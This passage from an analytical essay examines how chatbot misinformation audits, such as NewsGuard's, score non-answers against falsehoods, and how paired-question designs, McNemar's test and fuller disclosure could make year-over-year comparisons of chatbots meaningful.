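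Refusals may also matter less in ordinary use than in experiments. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that they made up about 2.5 percent of sampled responses in one public collection of chat logs and under 1 percent in another, and that users complained more about poor answers than about refusals.

The most relevant evidence on the harm of non-answers is an experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023). *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports that 2,159 Americans were shown 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 below each headline. Its verdict on two of the 20 false headlines was "unsure", and participants who saw that verdict were 9 percentage points more likely to believe those headlines than participants who saw no fact-check. A non-answer about a false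 claim may therefore be worse than no response, perhaps because people take "unsure" to mean "possibly true".

ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment offers no direct comparison between a non-answer and a falsehood. The closest comparison is with the four true headlines it wrongly called false, for which belief fell by 13 points. If the two effects are comparable, a non-answer, with its 9-point effect, did about 70 percent as much damage as an error. That estimate is very rough because it rests on two headlines and an old model, and the interval for the 9-point effect runs from 2 to 16 points. Neither DeVerna and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues tested what people do after a refusal, such as searching for the answer or giving up.

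### The break-even weight

The disagreement is easier to handle as a number. Let a correct answer cost 0, a falsehood 1 and a non-answer *λ*. The average loss per prompt is then

*F* + *λN*

With *λ* = 0 this is the false-claim rate, and with *λ* = 1 it is the monitor's fail rate. Someone who believes that errors are worse than abstentions (*λ* < 1) and that a non-answer is still a failure (*λ* > 0) has only ruled out values outside that range, and could set *λ* at 0.3 or 0.8.

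For the ten chatbots that NewsGuard compared, the loss was 18 + 31*λ* in August 2024 and 35 in August 2025, where *λ* is the harm of a non-answer relative to that of a falsehood. The two losses are equal when *λ* is 17/31, or about 0.55. The chatbots therefore did worse in 2025 if a falsehood does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a non-answer, and better if it does less.

The weight also implies how confident a chatbot should be before it answers. Under Chow's rule, it should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty for declining, here the weight. A weight of 0.55 corresponds to a threshold of 45 percent. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should decline unless it is more likely to be right than wrong is using a weight of 0.5 or less, and should therefore prefer the August 2024 results. At 0.5 the margin is small, with losses of 33.5 for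 August 2024 and 35 for the other audit.

Sampling error makes the break-even weight much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. With a within-claim correlation of 0.1, the rise in false claims could be anywhere from 3 to 31 points. If we hold the fall in non-responses at 31 points, the break-even weight could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Both false claims and non-responses fell between July 2024 and July 2025, so the loss fell over that period at every value of the weight *λ*.

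Using a single weight also ignores the differences between types of prompt. Suppose refusing a malign-actor prompt does no harm, and *λ* applies only to the other two types. If a third of the non-responses in August 2024 were refusals of malign-actor prompts, in line with their share of the prompts, the break-even weight rises from 0.55 to 0.82. If more than 45 percent were, it exceeds 1, and the chatbots of 2025 would have done worse even if failing to answer an honest question is as bad as answering it falsely. Whether chatbots improved over the year could therefore depend on how the non-responses divided among the three types of prompt.

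### DeepSeek's 83 percent

The weight given to non-answers also affects comparisons between chatbots. In January 2025, NewsGuard tested the newly released DeepSeek with the prompts from its December 2024 audit. Wang, Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’*, report that DeepSeek repeated false claims 30 percent of the time, gave non-answers 53 percent of the time and debunked the claims 17 percent of the time. Its fail rate, which combines false claims and non-answers, tied it for tenth place among eleven chatbots. The other ten had a lower average fail rate in December, at 62 percent, but on average they repeated false claims more often than DeepSeek (40.33 percent) and gave non-answers less often (21.67 percent).

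DeepSeek ties with the average chatbot when *λ* is about 0.33. It does better than average at lower weights and worse at higher ones.

| Loss per 100 prompts (lower is better) | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 0.33 | *λ* = 0.45 | *λ* = 0.55 | *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chatbots, August 2024 | 18 | 28 | 32 | 35 | 49 |
| Ten chatbots, August 2025 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | 30 | 47 | 54 | 59 | 83 |
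| Ten chatbots, December 2024 | 40 | 47 | 50 | 52 | 62 |

NewsGuard's two headlines, that DeepSeek did badly and that chatbots got worse over the year, are both correct if non-answers are given any weight between 0.33 and 0.55. But NewsGuard ranked DeepSeek with a weight of 1 and compared the two Augusts with a weight of 0. Using 1 for both would have shown the chatbots improving over the year, and using 0 for both would have put DeepSeek ahead of the average.

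DeepSeek's low false-claim rate does not indicate superior knowledge. When it answered, it was wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the others. The Fortune article *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the chatbot gave October 2023 as the end of its training data, more than a year before the December audit. Many of its non-answers were therefore probably abstentions on events missing from that data. Kalai and colleagues would want it to abstain in such cases.

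The result also depends on how analysts classified a few responses. DeepSeek's scores correspond to 9 falsehoods, 16 non-answers and 5 debunks. If analysts had classified one of the non-answers as a hedged falsehood, the break-even weight would have been about 0.25, and if they had classified one of the falsehoods as a non-answer, it would have been about 0.39. Some responses must have been hard to classify, since Meyer quotes Wang and colleagues as saying that DeepSeek relayed the Chinese government's position on three of the ten narratives, although the prompts had nothing to do with China.

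## How to design, report and read a year-over-year comparison

The news audits used different questions each time, so they cannot show how chatbots now respond to questions they used to decline. An auditor could find out by asking the old and new systems the same questions and recording how each response changed.

### A table of changed responses

This table uses invented counts for a chatbot that gets the same 200 questions two years in a row.

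| | Correct this year | False this year | Non-answer this year | Total last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct last year | 100 | 8 | 2 | 110 |
| False last year | 9 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| Non-answer last year | 16 | 32 | 12 | 60 |
| Total this year | 125 | 60 | 15 | 200 |

An ordinary audit would publish only the totals, which show the false-claim rate doubling from 15 to 30 percent and the error rate among answers rising from 21.4 to 32.4 percent. But of the 40 new falsehoods, 32 came from questions the chatbot had declined last year and 8 from questions it had answered correctly. It also corrected 9 of last year's falsehoods. On the 137 questions it answered in both years, its error rate fell slightly, from 21.2 to 20.4 percent.

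A false-claim rate counts responses that went from non-answer to false together with those that went from correct to false, but the two changes mean different things. The 32 responses that used to be non-answers mean that the chatbot has become less cautious, and its developer might remove many of these false answers by making it decline uncertain questions again. The 8 that used to be correct mean that it now fails at something it could do before, and more caution would not restore the correct answers. The same totals could also come from a chatbot that gives false answers to 34 questions it used to get right, has corrected only 5 old falsehoods, and correctly answers 45 of the 60 questions it used to decline.

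Even the full table doesn't show what the old chatbot would have said if it had answered those 32 questions. If it would have got most of them right, the new one has become worse at them as well as less cautious. Only best guesses collected from the old chatbot last year could show whether that happened.

Statisticians use McNemar's test to judge whether the changes could be due to chance. The test counts only the questions whose outcome changed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with two methods and 20 problems. One method solves 8 problems that the other gets wrong and fails on 1 that the other gets right. The test ignores the remaining 11, where both methods have the same outcome. If each difference were equally likely to favor either method, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4 percent of the time. The test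 is more powerful than a comparison of two separate samples because, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes, it controls for the difficulty of each question.

When responses have three possible outcomes, an auditor should run the test more than once. In the invented table, 40 responses became false and 10 stopped being false. Chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 40,000 times, so the chatbot does state more falsehoods. But 8 responses went from correct to false and 9 from false to correct, which is no evidence of a shift between correct and false responses. In the alternative history with the same totals, 34 would have gone from correct to false and 5 from false to correct, a split that chance is very unlikely to produce.

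The test needs roughly 7.85 × *s* / *δ*² questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5 percent significance level. Here *s* is the share of questions on which the model starts or stops making a false claim, and *δ* is the change in the false-claim rate. If *s* is 25 percent, as in the table, detecting a 10-point rise takes about 200 questions. With a different set of questions each year, it would take nearly 300 in each set. Both numbers are higher if several prompts concern the same claim. Very small differences are impractical to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of two models that split 241 disputed questions almost evenly, where telling them apart would take more than two million questions.

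Some responses will differ between two runs of an unchanged system. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well models know Australian clinical policy, ran one model twice under identical conditions and got the same result in 276 of 284 cases. At that rate, about 6 of the 200 responses in the table would change without any update. An auditor should run the old system twice to learn how much change to expect from repetition alone.

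### Who has compared the same questions

Researchers who study model updates already count some of these changes. They call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. In the invented table, the rate is 8 out of 110, or 7.3 percent, but it rises to 9.1 percent if the two new non-answers also count as wrong. An overall gain can hide such losses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a test in which models judged the relevance of search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7 percent of the cases that the older model had got right.

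Three studies of models that answer questions about images treat non-answers separately. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the negative flip rate to correct answers that a model loses when it learns to abstain, which is the "correct, now declined" cell. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) compares two methods of generating answers from the same model. They had the same accuracy on 2,424 questions, but one kept only half as many justified abstentions as the other, and almost all the missing ones became wrong answers. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) provides complete tables of moves between answers and several kinds of refusal for 900 pairs of images and questions, with intervals that account for many questions sharing an image.

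NewsGuard made a similar comparison outside the laboratory, with a consumer chatbot. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, gave the same prompts about 100 false narratives to ChatGPT-3.5 in January 2023 and to ChatGPT-4 in March. ChatGPT-3.5 advanced 80 of the narratives and ChatGPT-4 advanced all 100. Chance would very rarely produce 20 changes in one direction and none in the other, and harder narratives cannot explain the increase because the prompts were the same.

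The comparison still doesn't show how many of the 20 the older version had answered correctly. Arvanitis and colleagues describe its responses to them as "debunks or statements highlighting the harms of misinformation", which combines two rows of the table. The prompts also asked for false material, such as an article by a conspiracy theorist, so the result mainly shows that the newer version was more likely to comply. ChatGPT-4 may have been able to identify the narratives as false.

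### Why old questions and old products are hard to reuse

A false news claim becomes easier to refute as fact-checkers respond to it. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, by Wack and others, reports signs that this happens through training data. When a correction was available before a model's training ended, the model echoed the correction's specific vocabulary. A newer model might therefore do better than its predecessor on last year's claims only because people have since debunked them.

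This bias favors the newer system. If an auditor repeats last year's claims and finds improvement, the debunks may explain it. A worse result despite the debunks is stronger evidence of deterioration than a worse result on fresh claims would be.

Companies also respond to the tests. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, the queries no longer produced an AI summary, and Google said responses to some of the queries had already changed. Once an auditor has shown a question to a company, that question no longer measures how the company's product handles similar questions.

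Old versions of consumer products are even harder to test, because developers replace them and often do not say which model a user is getting. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, could not tell which versions people were using in apps or online, so it tested three Gemini models through Google's programming interface. Such interfaces give auditors more control, but they can leave out instructions, safeguards and search features that affect what users see.

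For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tracked models during the 2024 US election through programming interfaces rather than chatbot platforms. The platforms limited the number of questions and personalized responses based on past chats, so a valid study on them would have required new accounts every day. The researchers also collected a broad range of responses because nobody could collect them later.

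A chatbot that searches can change when its search index does, even if the model stays the same. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) recommends comparing old and new versions of the index as carefully as two versions of a model, running each question several times. It also warns that a changed answer is not necessarily worse.

### Archived models, lasting questions and matched claims

An auditor who still has access to an older model can test both it and the new model on this year's claims. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, although comparing generations was not their main purpose. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. GPT-5 got 85.0 percent right and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0 percent. Both models got the same questions,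 so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the gap.

But GPT-4o mini is also a smaller model, so the 16 points do not measure a year of progress. It also searched the web of 2026 rather than the web of its own time. An old model without search has a different problem, because its training data may end before recent events. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out that a claim's date is an imperfect guide to whether the model knows about the event, since a new claim can concern an old event. Running an old model on new claims therefore shows what the model contributes to today's product, but it doesn't recreate last year's product.

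The same approach can isolate the effect of web search, which NewsGuard blames for the rise in false claims. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy was 89 to 97 percent with search on and 51 to 61 percent with it off. In *AusClinBench*, search improved all ten models, even on questions for which the easiest answer to find online was outdated or came from another country. The researchers had expected search to hurt on those questions. Both tests used questions with a correct answer in a reliable source, so they provide little evidence about data voids, but they make it unlikely that search makes chatbots less accurate in general.

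Auditors don't need access to an old model if someone recorded its responses at the time to a fixed set of questions whose answers should not change. Cen and colleagues put such a set to 12 models from July to November 2024. They wrote 158 questions whose answers should not depend on how the election campaign developed, such as the date of the election, and 415 whose answers might, such as which candidate voters trusted more on an issue. They also included 32 unrelated questions from standard benchmarks. A change in responses to the 158 would point to a change in the model, while a change in responses to the 415 could also reflect the news. Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some of which matched no announced update. They measured how much the wording and meaning of responses changed, but not whether responses became less true.

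Even questions chosen for their lasting answers can go out of date. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, notes that US election procedures differ between states and can change between election cycles. An auditor would have to check every answer each year and drop questions whose answers had changed. Publishing the questions, as Cen and colleagues did, lets others check the work but also lets developers train on them, so an annual audit should keep some unpublished. A test made only of settled facts would also miss the breaking news that NewsGuard wants to cover.

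For breaking news, the remaining option is to match new claims to old ones on the characteristics that make them hard. The fact-checking study suggests one such characteristic, whether a fact-checker has already addressed the claim. Others are the claim's age, topic and amount of reliable coverage. None of the news audits discussed so far appears to have done this, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded.

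Drawing a large random sample each time is simpler. In August 2023, NewsGuard (2023) retested ChatGPT-4 on a random sample of 100 narratives, and the chatbot advanced 98 of them. That March, it had advanced all 100 of a different set. The similar scores are weak evidence that the two sets were equally hard, because a chatbot that fails on nearly everything will score about the same on almost any set. With only ten claims, as in the later audits, a random draw could easily be much harder one year than the next.

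The most informative annual audit would use two sets of questions. The first would be a private core of a few hundred lasting questions, used for the table of changed responses. The second would be fresh news claims, which the auditor would put to the new products and any older models still available.

### What an audit should publish

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a change between two audits:

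- The number of correct, false and non-answer responses for each system and each type of prompt, with hedged falsehoods shown separately.
- The error rate among answers, and the lowest and highest forced-answer error rates that the counts allow.
- The number of distinct claims, and intervals that allow for responses about the same claim being alike.
- Every change since the last audit in the claims, prompts, products, search settings and scoring rules.

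Most of this requires no extra work from an auditor, because the analysts have already classified every response. NewsGuard (2025) published all three counts for June 2025, so readers can calculate that the forced-answer error rate was between 28.5 and 40 percent. The same three counts for each chatbot and prompt type would fit in a small table.

The number of claims affects the margin of error. According to NPR's method note, its 30 questions came from 15 false narratives, with a neutral and a leading question for each, so each narrative accounts for 12 of the 180 chatbot responses. At a within-claim correlation of 0.1, those 180 responses carry as much information as about 86 independent ones. If every question had its own narrative, each narrative would account for 6 responses, and the 180 would carry as much information as 120 independent ones.

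NPR's account of its scoring is a good model for other audits. Its reporters asked whether each response began by answering or challenging the question correctly, whether it accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They counted a response with three yeses as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and any mixture as "muddled". Readers can therefore tell how a falsehood with a late caveat would be scored. *AusClinBench* also discloses changes of method, and labels its July 2026 experiments as not comparable with its later results because the scoring had changed.

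Survey researchers have faced the same problems of definition and disclosure. Smith (1999) recounts that a 1992 book found more than a dozen overlapping and contradictory definitions of terms such as "response rate" and "completion rate", much as "fail rate" and "hallucination rate" now have several meanings. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has since published standard formulas. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* says a response rate cannot by itself show how much error nonresponse has caused, but calls calculating it "a critical first step".

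AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members to disclose some items as soon as they release results. These include the sponsor, the dates, the exact question wording and, for surveys based on random samples, the sampling error and whether it allows for clustering. For content analysis, the closest equivalent to rating chatbot responses, members must describe the coding scheme and say how many people did the coding and whether their agreement was measured. Within 30 days of a request, members must also provide enough information about what happened to each sampled case for others to compute response rates.

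AAPOR's code does not bind companies that audit chatbots, but most of it would suit them. The 30-day rule would be too slow, because a change in non-answers can account for the entire change reported in a headline, and by then the headline has spread. AAPOR wants the items that must be disclosed immediately to be easy to find, so that readers don't have to "navigate multiple sources or links". NewsGuard, by contrast, asks readers to fill in a form on its web pages to get the full reports of its January and May 2026 audits.

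### Checking a claim from two published figures

Readers seldom get a full report, but if an article includes both the rise in false claims and the non-response rates, the following order of checks works reasonably well. The figures are from NewsGuard's August comparison, in which false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent and non-responses fell from 31 percent to zero.

1. Find out whether the headline rate covers all prompts or only those that got an answer. NewsGuard's covers all prompts.
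2. Compare the two changes. Newly answered prompts can account for the whole rise in false claims only if non-responses fell by at least as many points, as they did here.
3. Subtract both rates from 100 to get the correct share, which also rose.
4. Divide the false claims by the share of prompts answered to get the error rate among answers, which rose much less than the headline rate.
5. Add the non-responses to the false claims to find the highest possible forced-answer error rate. The lowest is the false-claim rate itself. If the ranges for the two years overlap, as they do here, the direction of the underlying change is unknown.
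6. Look for changes in the questions, products or scoring, and for the number of distinct claims. With ten new claims each time, even ranges that did not overlap would be weak evidence.
7. Look for a system that answered everything in both years, as Perplexity did. Answering more often cannot explain a change in its results.

If the article gives no non-response rates, a reader can't get beyond the first check.

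### What different wordings claim

The same result can support one description of a trend and not another.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Chatbots state falsehoods more often" | A higher false-claim rate on the same prompts or equally hard ones |
| "Chatbots are less truthful" | A higher error rate on questions that they answered both times |
| "Chatbots know less" | A higher forced-answer error rate on the same questions, with web search off |
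| "Users meet more falsehoods" | False-claim rates on the questions people really ask, and how often they ask them |

"Chatbots state falsehoods more often" describes behavior, so its truth doesn't depend on why the rate changed. It is true of the chatbot in the invented table. NewsGuard's press release uses similar wording when it reports how often chatbots spread false claims "when prompted with questions about controversial news topics". That qualification is worth keeping because the rate would be different for other questions.

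"Less truthful" suggests that a chatbot's statements have become less reliable. A higher error rate among all its answers is not enough to show this, since the rate can rise just because the chatbot has started answering harder questions. The chatbot in the table was slightly more accurate on the questions it answered in both years, so calling it less truthful would be misleading. Some people would call any chatbot less truthful if it guesses where it used to say it didn't know. They should say that it guesses more, which the table shows.

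The claim that chatbots "know less" is stronger still, and it is an odd way to describe a chatbot that looks things up. Suzgun and colleagues attribute more than 70 percent of the errors in their study to retrieving the wrong source or failing to find relevant material. A chatbot could make more of these errors because the web had changed, even if its model had learned a great deal.

Whether users see more falsehoods depends on what they ask, and real questions differ from those in an audit. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025, only 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots there. Many of the posts people ask about are also true, whereas NewsGuard's audits consist entirely of false claims. According to *Fact-check?*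 (2026), when Grok gave a true or false verdict on these posts, it judged 51.4 percent of them true, though it can be wrong.

If 5 in every 100 news questions concerned a false claim, a rise in the false-claim rate on those questions from 18 to 35 percent would add less than one falsehood per 100 questions. Errors on the other 95 could easily matter more. The total number of falsehoods users see also depends on how many people use chatbots for news. Suzgun and colleagues cite surveys that found about 7 percent of news consumers worldwide do so each week, and that the share is growing. Users could therefore see more falsehoods in total even if chatbots became more accurate.

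How often users meet falsehoods also depends on what they do after a non-answer. Suppose everyone who got one in August 2024 had turned to a search engine, and 15 percent of those searches had returned only false information, as in NPR's test two years later. Users would then have met a falsehood after about 23 percent of the prompts instead of 18 percent. The OECD database's headline that chatbots nearly doubled the "rate of misinformation spread" suggests that more misinformation reached the public, but NewsGuard measured only how chatbots responded to its analysts.
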